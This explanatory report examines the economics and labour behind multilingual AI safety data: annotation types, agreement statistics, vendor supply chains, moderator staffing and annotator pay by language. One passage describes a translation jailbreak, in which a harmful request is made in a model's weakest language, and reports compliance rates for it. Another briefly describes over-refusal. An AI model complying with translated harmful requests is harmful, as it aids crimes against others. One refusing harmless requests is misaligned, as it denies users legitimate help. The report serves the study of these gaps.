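# The economics and labour conditions behind multilingual safety data for AI systems

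## What is multilingual safety data, and who makes it?

Multilingual safety data consist of labelled examples, test prompts and human judgements in more than one language. Developers use them to teach AI systems what is harmful and to check that the systems have learned it. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a collection of web pages, books and computer code. The collection contains insults, threats and instructions for crime, and without further training the model will readily produce similar text. Developers therefore train it again on examples of requests it should decline and answers that people prefer, and many add a separate filter. Social media companies need similar data for the software that screens their users' posts.

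Annotators are the people who label, write, translate or rate safety data, for pay or as volunteers. Most published safety data is in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) lists 144 open datasets on the safety of language models released between June 2018 and December 2024, of which 113 are only in English. To make data in another language, a developer has to find people who speak it, know what gives offence in it, and are willing to spend working hours reading offensive material. Who these people are, what they earn and how their work is checked may partly explain why the data for many languages is scarce, narrow or unreliable.

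### Four kinds of safety data

To see how the kinds differ, suppose that speakers of some language commonly insult people from a town called Marram by calling them "ladder-borrowers", meaning people who never return what they borrow. Anyone reading a literal English translation would see a remark about ladders.

Labelled posts are the oldest and simplest kind of safety data. Someone writes online, "Another ladder-borrower has opened a shop on our street", and an annotator marks the post as hateful, abusive or neutral. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, learns from thousands of these labelled posts how to label new ones. AfriHate, a collection of posts in African languages, uses those three labels, but there is no common standard. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found at least ten incompatible labelling schemes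 among the 21 resources they audited, so a post labelled "hateful" in one dataset may be labelled only "offensive" in another.

Prompts are the requests that users type to a chatbot. "Write a sign telling ladder-borrowers to keep out of my shop" is a harmful prompt. "Where does the word ladder-borrower come from?" contains the same insult but is harmless. Developers need both kinds, since a model trained only on the harmful version may learn to refuse every sentence containing the word, which is called over-refusal. Both kinds also train guard models, separate models that classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides such contrasts in ten African languages. Each scenario in the dataset has two safe and two unsafe prompts, so that the setting stays the same and only the user's intention changes. Some annotators do red-teaming, which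 means writing harmful prompts to find out which ones get past a model's defences, so that developers can fix the weaknesses.

Preference ratings and refusals concern the chatbot's answer. A chatbot asked for the shop sign might write it, or it might decline and offer a sign with the opening hours instead. An annotator who sees both answers picks the second. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use many such choices to train a scoring model that predicts which answer annotators would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, uses the choices to adjust the chatbot directly, without a scoring model. Annotators can also write good refusals for the chatbot to imitate. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and named the lack of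 preference data in low-resource languages as one reason models are less safe outside English.

An evaluation set consists of prompts that developers keep out of training. A tester sends the request for the sign to a finished model, and a person or another model records whether it complied, refused or failed to understand. The result means little if the model was trained on the same material, so Azime and colleagues divided their dataset by scenario. The roughly 1,000 test prompts in each language come from situations that appear nowhere in the training portion. Röttger and colleagues counted 144 safety datasets that anyone can download. Of these, 112 are for testing models, and only six consist of example conversations made for training them. The count does not measure what companies hold privately.

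### Measuring agreement with kappa

Whether "ladder-borrower" is hateful or just rude is a matter of judgement. Researchers therefore often give the same items to two or more annotators and report how far they agree. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead when harmful posts are rare, as they are in most ordinary text. Suppose that two annotators read the same 100 posts, that each calls 10 of them hateful, and that they agree on 90:

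| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not hateful | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Ninety per cent looks impressive. But two annotators who ignored the posts and each marked a random tenth of them as hateful would also agree most of the time. Both would choose "hateful" with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would choose "not hateful" with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes 0.82 in all. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators actually filled:

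κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. This version is Cohen's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own rate of "hateful" labels. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, suggests thinking about disagreement instead. Here the annotators disagreed on 10 per cent of posts, compared with the 18 per cent expected by chance, so they avoided a little under half of the disagreement that chance would produce. The guide also recommends looking at the rare class, here hateful posts, by itself. Of the 15 posts that at least one annotator called hateful, the two agreed on only five.

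Kappa depends on how common the harmful class is. If each annotator had called 50 posts hateful and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80, with the same number of disputed posts. A widely used scale calls anything from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but the cut-offs rest on its makers' opinion. Kappa also measures whether annotators agree, not whether their labels are correct. Two annotators from a distant region who had never heard of Marram would both mark the shop post as neutral, and kappa would count that as agreement.

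Krippendorff's alpha is a common agreement measure for datasets with more than two annotators, or with items that some annotators skipped. Readers can interpret it in much the same way. For the 100 posts above, it is about 0.45.

### How the text came into the language

A dataset can cover a language without containing any text written by a speaker of that language. Researchers call the origin of a text its provenance.

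Native-authored text is originally written in the target language. A speaker composes the ladder-borrower post, or a researcher collects it from social media. Software produces machine-translated text from a source in another language, usually English. If the English prompt depends on an English insult, the translation may be grammatical but no longer insulting. Transcreated text also starts in another language, but a native speaker translates it and adapts the content to the local culture, perhaps replacing the English insult with "ladder-borrower". Synthetic text comes from a language model, which may write directly in the target language or in English for later translation.

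Hybrid datasets are common. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 test sets and classed 25 as hybrids. Azime and colleagues' dataset, for example, combines synthetic, machine-translated text with labels and corrections from people who know the countries concerned. The team consulted two experts on AI governance in Africa when drawing up its ten categories of harm, then had Grok 3, a commercial model, write country-specific scenarios in English. Three native speakers from the relevant country judged each scenario for plausibility and cultural authenticity. Grok 3 then wrote the prompts and answers, and native speakers labelled the prompts. The team used Google's translation service to translate everything into the African languages, and annotators checked and corrected the wording.

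Because of cases like this, Onuoha and colleagues record separately who wrote a text and who reviewed it. The Hausa prompts in *TukaBench* (2026), a test of whether models resist manipulation in African languages, are machine translations that native speakers edited. Another Hausa set in their audit has prompts that native speakers wrote but no independent native speaker reviewed. Onuoha and colleagues also examine each language in a dataset separately, because a collection advertised as professionally transcreated may include languages that its makers added later by machine.

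### What makes a language less-resourced

Languages with little of this material are usually called "low-resource" or "less-resourced", even if they have many speakers. Mustafa and Wu distinguish three kinds of scarcity that these terms tend to blur. Data scarcity is a lack of digital text for a model to learn the language from. Evaluation scarcity is a lack of tests designed for the language. Institutional scarcity is a lack of research centres, annotation capacity and community representation in making such tests.

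Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, nearly 3 per cent of humanity, but researchers commonly class it as low-resource because of its small presence online. Estimates of that presence differ widely. W3Techs (2026), which surveys websites, found English on 49.7 per cent of the sites whose language it could identify; its page *Usage of Bengali as content language broken down by web panels* (2026) puts Bengali below 0.1 per cent. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, uses another method to estimate shares of web pages and arrives at 1.48 per cent for Bengali and 20.08 per cent for English. By either estimate, Bengali has far less text online than its number of speakers would suggest.

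Bengali is comparatively well covered by tests. Mustafa and Wu place it with Arabic and Indonesian among the languages with the most extensive native-authored evaluation in their review. For one Bengali test, BengaliMoralBench, 30 speakers wrote 3,000 items by hand, including some on local subjects such as good manners during a power cut. Swahili is also comparatively well supplied with safety data. Some researchers class it as low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Onuoha and colleagues instead treat it as mid-resource, because more safety data is available in Swahili than in Hausa.

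Institutions seem to account for much of this. Mustafa and Wu observe that native-authored tests tend to exist where an institution has invested in them, and AfriHate alone required more than 20 institutions. Annotators' pay and working conditions can't explain the shortage of Bengali web pages, but they could affect tests, labels and preference ratings, which exist only if someone recruits speakers to produce them.

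### Two supply routes

AI companies mostly buy this labour through vendors, which find the annotators. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, uses "data work" to cover annotation, labelling, transcription and content moderation (reviewing users' posts for a platform). Some vendors employ staff in offices similar to call centres, while others run online platforms where freelancers pick up tasks from home. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most data workers are nominally independent freelancers on platforms such as Appen and ClickWorker. In a statement reproduced in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, confirms that several data work platforms engage and manage the people who choose between its models' answers and probe the models for weaknesses.

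The supply chain can be long and hard to trace, and annotators often do not know which system their labels will train. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identifies 17 firms that carry out annotation or content moderation on the continent. Some, including Sigma AI and Toloka AI, give labelling work to Africans without having an office there. A worker's contract may say "customer service representative" when the job combines labelling, moderation and customer support. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites an investigation in which Kenyan annotators on Remotasks did not know that the platform belonged to Scale AI, which supplies data to large technology companies.

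University and community teams usually recruit speakers themselves. For *ALTO* (2026), a corpus on online gender-based violence in Levantine Arabic, Swahili and African French, civil-society organisations in Jordan, Kenya, Benin and Nigeria provided the main annotators from their own members and consultants, and native speakers on the research team reviewed the labels. Sometimes the researchers do the work themselves, as they did with all the cultural adaptation and annotation for *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which adapts an existing set of prompts to several African languages. This is common practice. In Röttger and colleagues' review, people wrote about half of the datasets by hand, and most of these writers were the researchers who published the datasets.

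Academic and non-profit teams made 69 of those 144 open datasets without any industry co-author, while purely industrial teams made 30. Studies of working conditions, however, deal largely with vendors' employees and freelancers. So the annotators whose working conditions are best known are mostly not the ones whose labels outsiders can inspect, and any argument that bad conditions produce bad data has to connect evidence from these two groups.

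A few projects combine the routes. *TukaBench* hired two native speakers for each of its seven languages through Upwork, a commercial marketplace for freelancers, after screening them for fluency and experience. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) assembled 6,448 prompts, each pairing a short text with an image, from six Asian countries and territories. Vendors supplied the raters in Singapore and India, while volunteer research teams did the work in Bangladesh, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. No country used both routes, so a difference between the Indian and Bangladeshi prompts could come from how the annotators were hired or from the country they live in.

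## Why do companies spend so little on safety data for most languages?

Much of the cost of a safety dataset does not depend on how many people will use the system in that language. A company that wants 2,000 labelled prompts in Quechua has to write guidelines, find and train annotators and check their labels, just as it would for German. The return varies far more than the cost. A $50,000 dataset would take 0.1 per cent of a year's revenue from a language whose speakers bring the company $50 million, but 10 per cent if they bring in $500,000. A company that ranks languages by this percentage will start with English and may never get to Quechua.

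Part of the benefit also goes to people who pay nothing for it. A filter that catches calls to attack a minority protects members of that minority who have never opened the app. If the company publishes the data, its competitors can use it too, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. Economists call such side effects externalities. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to social media. They describe online hate as a cost that platforms impose on others, and want regulators to put a price on it.

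Companies do have one selfish reason to care about languages that earn them little. Someone who wants help with a crime can make the request in whatever language the model handles worst, then translate the answer. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested open models on harmful requests in 60 languages. One, Olmo 3.1, complied with none of the 200 original English requests but with about 14 per cent of the translated versions. This gives developers a motive to cover universal dangers such as weapons in every language, but much less reason to learn what a term like "ladder-borrower" means.

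### What people in the field report

For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 people who detect harmful content or build language tools in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Most worked at universities or local start-ups, and four had worked on trust and safety (the handling of harmful content) at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. One of the four said that the team at Meta put the United States first because the company earned most of its revenue in Western markets. This person also recalled that one social media company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010, and thought that much had changed since then, but not "the core structure and issues". Another practitioner's company had given Kenyan moderators posts in Swahili dialects they did not understand.

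Start-ups and vendors told Shahid and colleagues that large technology companies often wanted their tools and datasets but would not pay for them. A Quechua linguist who contacted Google said that the company proposed voluntary work, and the linguist worried that Google would appropriate the results. University teams also rely on free labour. A lecturer in Peru described asking volunteers to label only part of each Quechua dataset and waiting months for the labels, because people helping out of generosity cannot be rushed. Other researchers used undergraduates and could not offer them mental health support.

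Companies also make safety data more expensive for everyone else to produce. Meta, X and Reddit have restricted outside access to their users' posts, so some researchers now collect examples by hand, and others have stopped studying online harm. Those who do get posts spend part of their budget before labelling starts. Tamil researchers, for example, pay people to remove Kannada and Telugu posts, because language-identification software confuses the three languages when users mix them with English.

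These interviews are good evidence of how people in the field understand the priorities, but weaker evidence of the sums involved, since no one produced a budget and only four of the 22 had seen a large company from the inside. The general picture fits other research. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, which concentrates on Africa, also links weak moderation to companies' neglect of markets they regard as marginal for profit.

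### The 87 per cent figure

Shahid and colleagues repeat the widely quoted statistic that Meta devotes 87 per cent of its global misinformation budget to the United States, where about 10 per cent of its users live. The number probably goes back to internal Facebook documents that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained in 2021. According to Business Insider's summary of the Journal's report, *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years* (2021), employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling and removing false or misleading information. They spent 2.8 million of those hours, or about 87 per cent, on content posted in the United States.

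The "budget" is therefore a count of hours spent on misinformation alone in a single year. If Americans were a tenth of users, each of them still received roughly 60 times as many hours of this work as a user elsewhere. A Facebook spokesperson told the Journal that the company also planned to look into using artificial intelligence against misinformation and violent content. The count leaves out independent fact-checking organisations, which matter more abroad. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the company now relies on them outside the United States but has turned to Community Notes, which users write, at home, so the 2020 split no longer describes the current arrangement.

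Other documents from the same leak suggest what users in neglected markets saw. *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech* (Frenkel and Alba, 2021) describes a test from February 2019. A Facebook researcher opened an account as if living in Kerala and followed every recommendation for three weeks. The account filled with hate speech, misinformation and celebrations of violence. One account cannot show how common this was, but Facebook's staff had evidence of the problem well before 2020.

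Facebook did not disclose which languages its users encountered most, even for the United States. When a US senator asked for the top five there, Facebook (2021) replied that it was "unable to provide this information at this time".

### Moderators per language

European law has since made some of these numbers public. According to the European Commission, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report at least every six months on their moderation teams, including the languages that moderators know. The reports do not cover the annotators who train chatbots, but they are relevant to safety data because moderators produce labels as they work. X, formerly Twitter, trains its detection models partly on cases that its moderators have reviewed.

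One of X's half-yearly reports, for April to September, lists 1,275 moderators by primary language:

| Primary language | Moderators |
|---|---|
| English | 1,117 |
| German | 69 |
| French | 67 |
| Spanish | 15 |
| Portuguese | 5 |
| Italian | 1 |
| Bulgarian | 1 |

Some of these people speak a second language, which adds 41 Spanish speakers and 22 Portuguese speakers. The table covers only EU languages, so it excludes Arabic and Turkish.

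*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators with the volume of content in each language, because headcounts alone can mislead when far more people post in English than in Bulgarian. The volumes come from 375 million tweets posted on X in one day and a sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos. Relative to volume, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55 per cent as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5 per cent as many on X. About 16 million people in the EU used X in countries where it had no moderator for the national language.

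Revenue explains only part of this pattern. Italy is a wealthy market, yet X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, even though Italian had 78 times as many posts. YouTube gave most EU languages proportionally more moderators than English, with the notable exceptions of Spanish and Portuguese, whose speakers live mostly in Latin America. Both companies sell advertising but made quite different choices, so managers evidently have some discretion.

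Comparisons remain difficult because platforms fill in the forms differently. Platforms are supposed to break down their disclosures about automated moderation by all 24 official EU languages, but *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that only Facebook and Instagram did so in full. X covered seven languages, while YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat gave figures by country instead.

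Companies that use software still need people who know the language. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automation accounted for 99 per cent of spam removals in the EU in the first half of that year, but 49 per cent of removals for hateful conduct and 11 per cent for violence and incitement.

Tonneau and colleagues estimated what adequate staffing would cost. They had native speakers label tweets from September 2022 in eight languages, and found that 80 per cent of the hateful ones were still online five months later. They then simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by how hateful and how popular they look, and moderators review the highest-ranked first. With X's reported staffing, the system prevented an average of about a quarter of users' exposure to hate across the six languages with staffing figures. English, French and German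 users got meaningful protection, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "remained effectively unmoderated".

Preventing 80 per cent of exposure in all eight languages would have cost 7.9 per cent of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or about $400 million a year. Doing so in English alone would have cost 1.3 per cent. The other languages are expensive partly because they have many posts and partly because the software ranks those posts less accurately. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result. A shortage of good training data therefore keeps raising the cost of moderating a language, which makes the language look like an even worse investment.

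Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. They note that the United Kingdom can fine platforms up to 10 per cent of turnover. Their case is strong for English but weaker for all eight languages together, because the estimated cost of 7.9 per cent of revenue is a large sum and is not statistically distinguishable from the maximum fine. Fines also have to be credible. Germany already had a law requiring platforms to remove hate speech, but hateful German tweets were no more likely to disappear than others.

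### What one language costs

A dataset is much cheaper than a permanent team of moderators. If three annotators judge each of 2,000 prompts in one language, a size borrowed from AfriGuard, and each judgement takes one minute, the job takes 100 hours. Annotators' pay varies widely by country and employer, but wages would total $750 at $7.50 an hour and $1,800 at $18 an hour. The table shows the cost under other assumptions.

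| Work in one language | Hours | At $7.50 an hour | At $18 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 prompts, 3 annotators, 1 minute per judgement | 100 | $750 | $1,800 |
| The same prompts, 3 minutes per judgement | 300 | $2,250 | $5,400 |
| The same prompts, 5 annotators, 3 minutes per judgement | 500 | $3,750 | $9,000 |
| Speakers write the prompts (15 minutes each), then label them as in the first row | 600 | $4,500 | $10,800 |
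| 45,000 posts, 3 annotators, 100 posts an hour | 1,350 | $10,125 | $24,300 |

The last row is based on the size of a real project. For each language, Tonneau and colleagues had three people each label 45,000 tweets, and paid them between $5 and $24 an hour. They do not report the total cost, but their simulation assumes that a moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour. At that speed, each annotator would have worked for about eleven weeks, and wages would have totalled between $6,750 and $32,400 per language. Even at the top rate, labelling all eight languages would have cost about 0.005 per cent of Twitter's 2021 revenue.

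Wages matter more when a project needs hateful posts from ordinary conversation, because such posts are rare. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful, or about one in 345. Finding a single example in a random sample would take three annotators about ten hours in total and cost $50 to $250, so a thousand examples would cost at least $50,000. Several researchers who spoke to Shahid and colleagues avoided this expense by using toxicity software to pick out likely posts first. However, the software misses some relevant posts. Google's Perspective tool, for instance, applied American standards to Kenyan posts and missed that calling someone "dawg" is disrespectful there. If the software doesn't recognise a word such as "ladder-borrower", it won't select posts for annotators on the basis of that word.

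The wages for labelling a set of prompts, though, are clearly too low to stop a large company. Other costs are harder to see. Neuwinger and colleagues call recruiting native speakers for this sensitive work "costly and slow", and used language models to write their prompts instead. Tonneau and colleagues had to find 36 annotators through targeted outreach and screen them for language, experience and local knowledge. The lead researcher then checked the hidden test items in every batch of 2,500 tweets, returned the whole batch if the annotator had missed one, and reviewed each tweet that anyone had marked as hateful. If a smaller project needed a coordinator for two months at $4,000 a month, the $8,000 total would be more than four times the higher wage bill in the first row of the table.

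A dataset also goes out of date. A Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that during the Kenyan election of 2007–08, people spread hatred with the word *madoadoa*, meaning "spots". By the 2022 election, they had switched to phrases from a popular song. Someone has to notice the change, and industry staff told Shahid and colleagues that their own teams were often linguistically and culturally homogeneous.

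Recruitment, supervision and updates might bring the cost of a modest prompt set to tens of thousands of dollars per language. That cost can determine whether a university group in Peru is able to build the dataset at all. A company with billions in revenue could afford it many times over, so low priority better explains why it spends so little. Nobody senior is responsible for the language, and few customers complain in it.

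### Who else pays

Public and charitable money pays for some of the work that companies don't fund. Britain's foreign ministry, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation paid for the study by Tonneau and colleagues. International governments and research institutes fund AI4D Africa, a programme that supports African research laboratories and lets local researchers choose their own projects.

This money does not automatically reach the languages with the least data. Tonneau and colleagues needed existing classifiers to test, so they considered only languages that already had at least one public hate speech dataset. Shahid and colleagues add that researchers get little academic credit for building datasets in less-resourced languages, despite the effort.

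Companies can still benefit from work that others began. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, partnered with HausaNLP, a community of researchers working on Hausa, to bring African-language datasets into its multilingual Aya model.

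## What are annotators paid, and why does it depend on the language?

Wages may be a small expense for a large AI company, but they determine whether an annotator can afford to do the work. They vary widely by language. In 2026 Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers, offered up to $7.50 an hour for work in Telugu and up to $30 for work in Finnish, even though Telugu has more than ten times as many speakers. Much of the gap seems to come from where annotators live, and less of it from the language they know.

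### Outlier's advertised rates

Outlier recruits through a separate web page for each language, which makes its rates unusually easy to compare. *Fluent in Telugu?* follows the same template as the pages for Gujarati, Tamil, Malay, Mandarin and Finnish. It lists three general training tasks: ranking answers from an AI model, writing a short story on a given topic, and judging whether a model's text is factually accurate. Ranking answers produces preference ratings, which may include ratings of refusals, but Outlier does not mention harmful material and could pay a different rate for it.

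| Language | Where Outlier recruits | Advertised rate per hour | Date on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | India | up to $5.50 | 2026 |
| Telugu | India | up to $7.50 | 2026 |
| Gujarati | India | up to $7.50 | 2026 |
| Bengali | India | up to $7.50 | July 2026 |
| Indonesian | Indonesia | up to $7.50 | 2026 |
| Malay | Malaysia | up to $11 | 2026 |
| Mandarin | United States, Canada, United Kingdom | up to $20 | 2026 |
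| English | United States | $25 on average | 2025 |
| Finnish | Finland | up to $30 | 2026 |

All but one of these figures are maximums, so many annotators will earn less. The exception is the American figure, which is an average from Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*. Other Outlier advertisements for English in the United States give a much lower figure. The jobs also differ somewhat. Outlier wants Finnish speakers with some knowledge of science, technology or mathematics, which may raise the rate. The Indonesian work, advertised in Outlier's *Earn Up to $7.50/hr Speaking Indonesian*, consists of live conversations with a voice model and reviews of recorded ones.

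### Language or place?

The table cannot separate the effect of language on pay from the effect of location, because the two vary together. Outlier's Mandarin rate is for people in North America and Britain, while its Telugu rate is for people in India. The table has no rate for a Telugu speaker in Toronto or a Mandarin speaker in Chengdu.

Outlier hires people to work in English in both rich and poor countries, so its advertisements show how pay varies by country when the language is the same. *English Writing and Content Reviewing Expertise Sought for AI Training* gives a base rate of $5.50 an hour for people in India. Another Outlier advertisement, which describes the tasks in almost identical words, gives a base rate of $16.07 in the United States, £13.30 in Britain and €14.60 in Ireland. The American base rate is therefore nearly three times the Indian rate for the same tasks.

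Within India, the language makes much less difference to pay. Work in Tamil pays no more than work in English, while Telugu, Gujarati and Bengali pay up to $2 more. An Outlier advertisement lists average pay of $7.50 for Hindi, which has far more speakers than the other four Indian languages.

Voice work has a similar pay gap between countries. The top rate in Outlier's *Your Korean Conversational Skills Earn $31/hr While Shaping How AI Speaks Tomorrow*, which recruits in South Korea, is four times the top rate for Indonesian conversation in Indonesia.

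Speakers of less-resourced languages can earn high rates if they live in a rich country. SpaceXAI's *AI Tutor* (2026) offers people in the United States $35 to $45 an hour to record, label and translate material in Igbo, a language of south-eastern Nigeria. Applicants elsewhere learn their rate during recruitment. A reposted *AI Tutor* advertisement for Telugu lists the same rate, which is about five to six times Outlier's maximum in India. Location does not explain the whole difference, because the work is more specialised than Outlier's and some of the American jobs come with health insurance.

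Vendors sometimes state openly that pay depends on location. Invisible advertises its *Swahili Language Specialist* role at $6 to $65 an hour, depending on experience, expertise and "geographic location". Pay gaps between languages also predate the current advertisements. In 2023, Quartz reported that Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, was offering $3.24 to $4.51 an hour for creative writing in Turkish and $15.50 for the same work in Catalan.

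One exception is a project on AI for blind and partially sighted people, for which Outlier set a single ceiling of $15 for English speakers anywhere in the world. Another is Outlier's advertisement for Spanish conversation work in Germany at up to $7.50, which is oddly low for that country. Its text matches the Indonesian advertisement except for the language and location, so the rate may be a copying error.

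### The outside option

In economics, an annotator's outside option, the best other job open to them, sets the lowest pay they will accept. Suppose an hour of careful rating in either Telugu or Finnish is worth $40 to an AI company. A graduate in Hyderabad could earn $5 an hour in another job, and a graduate in Helsinki could earn $25. If a vendor offers $7.50 an hour, it will find annotators in Hyderabad but none in Helsinki. It has to offer more than $25 to hire the graduate in Helsinki, even if both would do equally good work.

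The best evidence for this explanation comes from online freelancing in general. In *The International Price of Remote Work*, Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues (2021) collected the profiles of about 100,000 people on a large platform where freelancers worldwide compete for jobs such as web design, writing and accounting. Each freelancer posts an hourly wage in dollars. They also collected records of 348,000 completed jobs, which showed what employers actually paid and which country each was in.

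Online workers with similar skills can earn different wages depending on where they live. The worker's country accounted for more than a third of the variation in wages, and Indians earned on average a third as much as Americans. The ratio between Outlier's pay rates for English work in India and the United States is almost exactly the same.

Brinatti and colleagues then compared people with similar experience, test scores and client ratings, and found that wages still rose with the average income of the worker's country. They estimate an elasticity of 0.21, which means roughly:

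wage relative to the US ≈ (income per person relative to the US)^0.21

In a country with a tenth of American income per person, the formula predicts an online wage about 62 per cent of the American one (0.1^0.21). Online work therefore greatly narrows the pay gap between countries but does not close it.

Freelancers in richer US states also ask for higher wages than similar freelancers in poorer states, with an elasticity of 0.26. They live under the same federal law and mostly work in the same language, so the pattern can occur without language differences. In a later version of *The International Price of Remote Work*, the worker's country explains almost a third of the variation in wages. The paper also uses workers' wage histories to argue that local job markets partly determine what they earn online.

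Local jobs are only part of the explanation, however. When a country's currency loses 10 per cent of its value against the dollar, local jobs paid in that currency also pay about 10 per cent less in dollars. If online pay simply followed local pay, it would fall by about as much, but Brinatti and colleagues found that it fell by less than 2 per cent in dollars. Competitors' wages also matter. When they rose by 1 per cent because of events abroad, a freelancer's own wage rose by about half a per cent.

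A web designer in Hyderabad competes with designers in Ukraine and the Philippines, but a Telugu annotator competes only with other people who read Telugu. Most of them live in India, and few have well-paid American or European alternatives that would pull the rate up. Local wages therefore probably affect pay more in annotation than in web design, although Brinatti and colleagues did not examine annotators separately.

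### Does scarcity raise pay?

Annotators may not earn more for working in languages where AI companies have little data. In *Bengali language Expert* (2026), an advertisement from 15 July, Scale AI tells applicants of Bengali that "most AI models today barely understand its nuance, tone, and emotional depth", but offers up to $7.50 an hour, the same as for Gujarati and Telugu.

The advertisement makes sense because Bengali data can be scarce even when people able to produce it are plentiful. Scale AI counts more than 270 million Bengali speakers and does not require previous experience. If thousands of suitable people apply at $7.50, it has no need to offer $15, however badly it wants the data. A data shortage raises wages only if someone will pay for enough new data to use up the supply of willing annotators, which is unlikely because companies give most languages low priority.

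Work in languages with fewer speakers does not reliably pay more. Dutch has several times as many speakers as Finnish, but Outlier's *Fluent in Dutch?* has the same $30 maximum as the Finnish work and also asks for scientific or technical knowledge. In India, Gujarati work pays no more than Hindi work. Malay work pays more than work in Indonesian, a closely related language with many more speakers, but Malaysia is also much richer than Indonesia, so either the number of speakers or national wealth could explain the difference. The same is true of Catalan and Turkish.

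Neither theory predicts every rate. Outlier's *Bring Your Voice to AI Training* offers up to $11 for Vietnamese in Vietnam, even though Vietnam is no richer than Indonesia and Vietnamese has a very large number of speakers. Outlier may be paying for acting ability, since the job involves performing a wide range of emotions, or it may have needed people quickly. Scarcity could well matter for a language with only a few thousand literate speakers, but Outlier's published rates are mostly for languages with millions.

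### Bargaining power and clients' budgets

What annotators could earn elsewhere sets a minimum for their pay. In the example of the two graduates, any wage between $5 and $40 would leave both the annotator in Hyderabad and the AI company better off. Where the wage falls in that range depends on bargaining power, and vendors have most of it.

Outlier describes a network of over 900,000 graduates. Each works alone and either accepts or refuses the posted rate. Confidentiality agreements stop them from discussing their projects, and they can't work out what their labels are worth because they don't know who the client is. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a language specialist in Portugal described people staying up all night to grab tasks before others did. Workers who compete like this are in a poor position to ask for higher pay.

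Differences between vendors also suggest that they have some choice:

| Vendor | Work | Advertised rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Welo Data | Checking Swahili translations in Kenya and Tanzania | $3.75 |
| RWS | Collecting and labelling Swahili data | $8 |
| Scale AI | Rating and writing Bengali in India | up to $7.50 |
| Prolific | Rating and writing Bengali | up to $20 |

Welo Data's *Translator Validator-Swahili Speakers (Remote)* asks for experienced linguists, who have to justify each choice in writing. RWS's *AI Data Specialist*, on a Kenyan job board, invites students and stay-at-home parents to apply and pays more than twice as much. If local alternatives exactly determined pay, the experienced linguists would not be paid less. The Bengali comparison is less clear, because Prolific's *Bengali* is open to people in several regions and the $20 is a typical upper limit for researchers'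 tasks on the platform.

Vendors' power can explain low pay, but it does not explain the gap between countries very well. On the platform that Brinatti and colleagues studied, freelancers set their own rates, and Indians still asked for far less than Americans.

Clients' budgets are another possible cause. Brinatti and colleagues could test this because many freelancers had worked for employers in several countries. For the same person's work, Indian employers paid 29 per cent less than American ones, and Pakistani employers paid 42 per cent less. Budgets evidently matter, but freelancers in both rich and poor countries worked mainly for employers in rich countries, so employers' location could not explain the large gap in wages.

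Outlier's lowest rate in India is for English and Tamil. This seems inconsistent with AI companies setting bigger budgets for languages that bring in more revenue, because English should then be one of the best-paid languages everywhere.

An hour of Telugu annotation in India costs a quarter as much as an hour of Finnish annotation in Finland. If wages were the main obstacle to producing safety data, developers would find it easier to build datasets in Telugu, Bengali and Gujarati than in Finnish. High labour costs therefore cannot explain the lack of data in these three languages, although low pay might still affect who applies, how long they stay and how carefully they work.

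### Pay in academic projects

University teams recruit from the same labour markets. Tonneau and colleagues paid their annotators $5 to $24 an hour, a range almost as wide as the gap between Outlier's Tamil and Finnish rates. Unlike Outlier's figures, these are wages people received for labelling hateful material. The lowest was below Outlier's maximum for Tamil, so a university project does not necessarily pay better than a commercial vendor.

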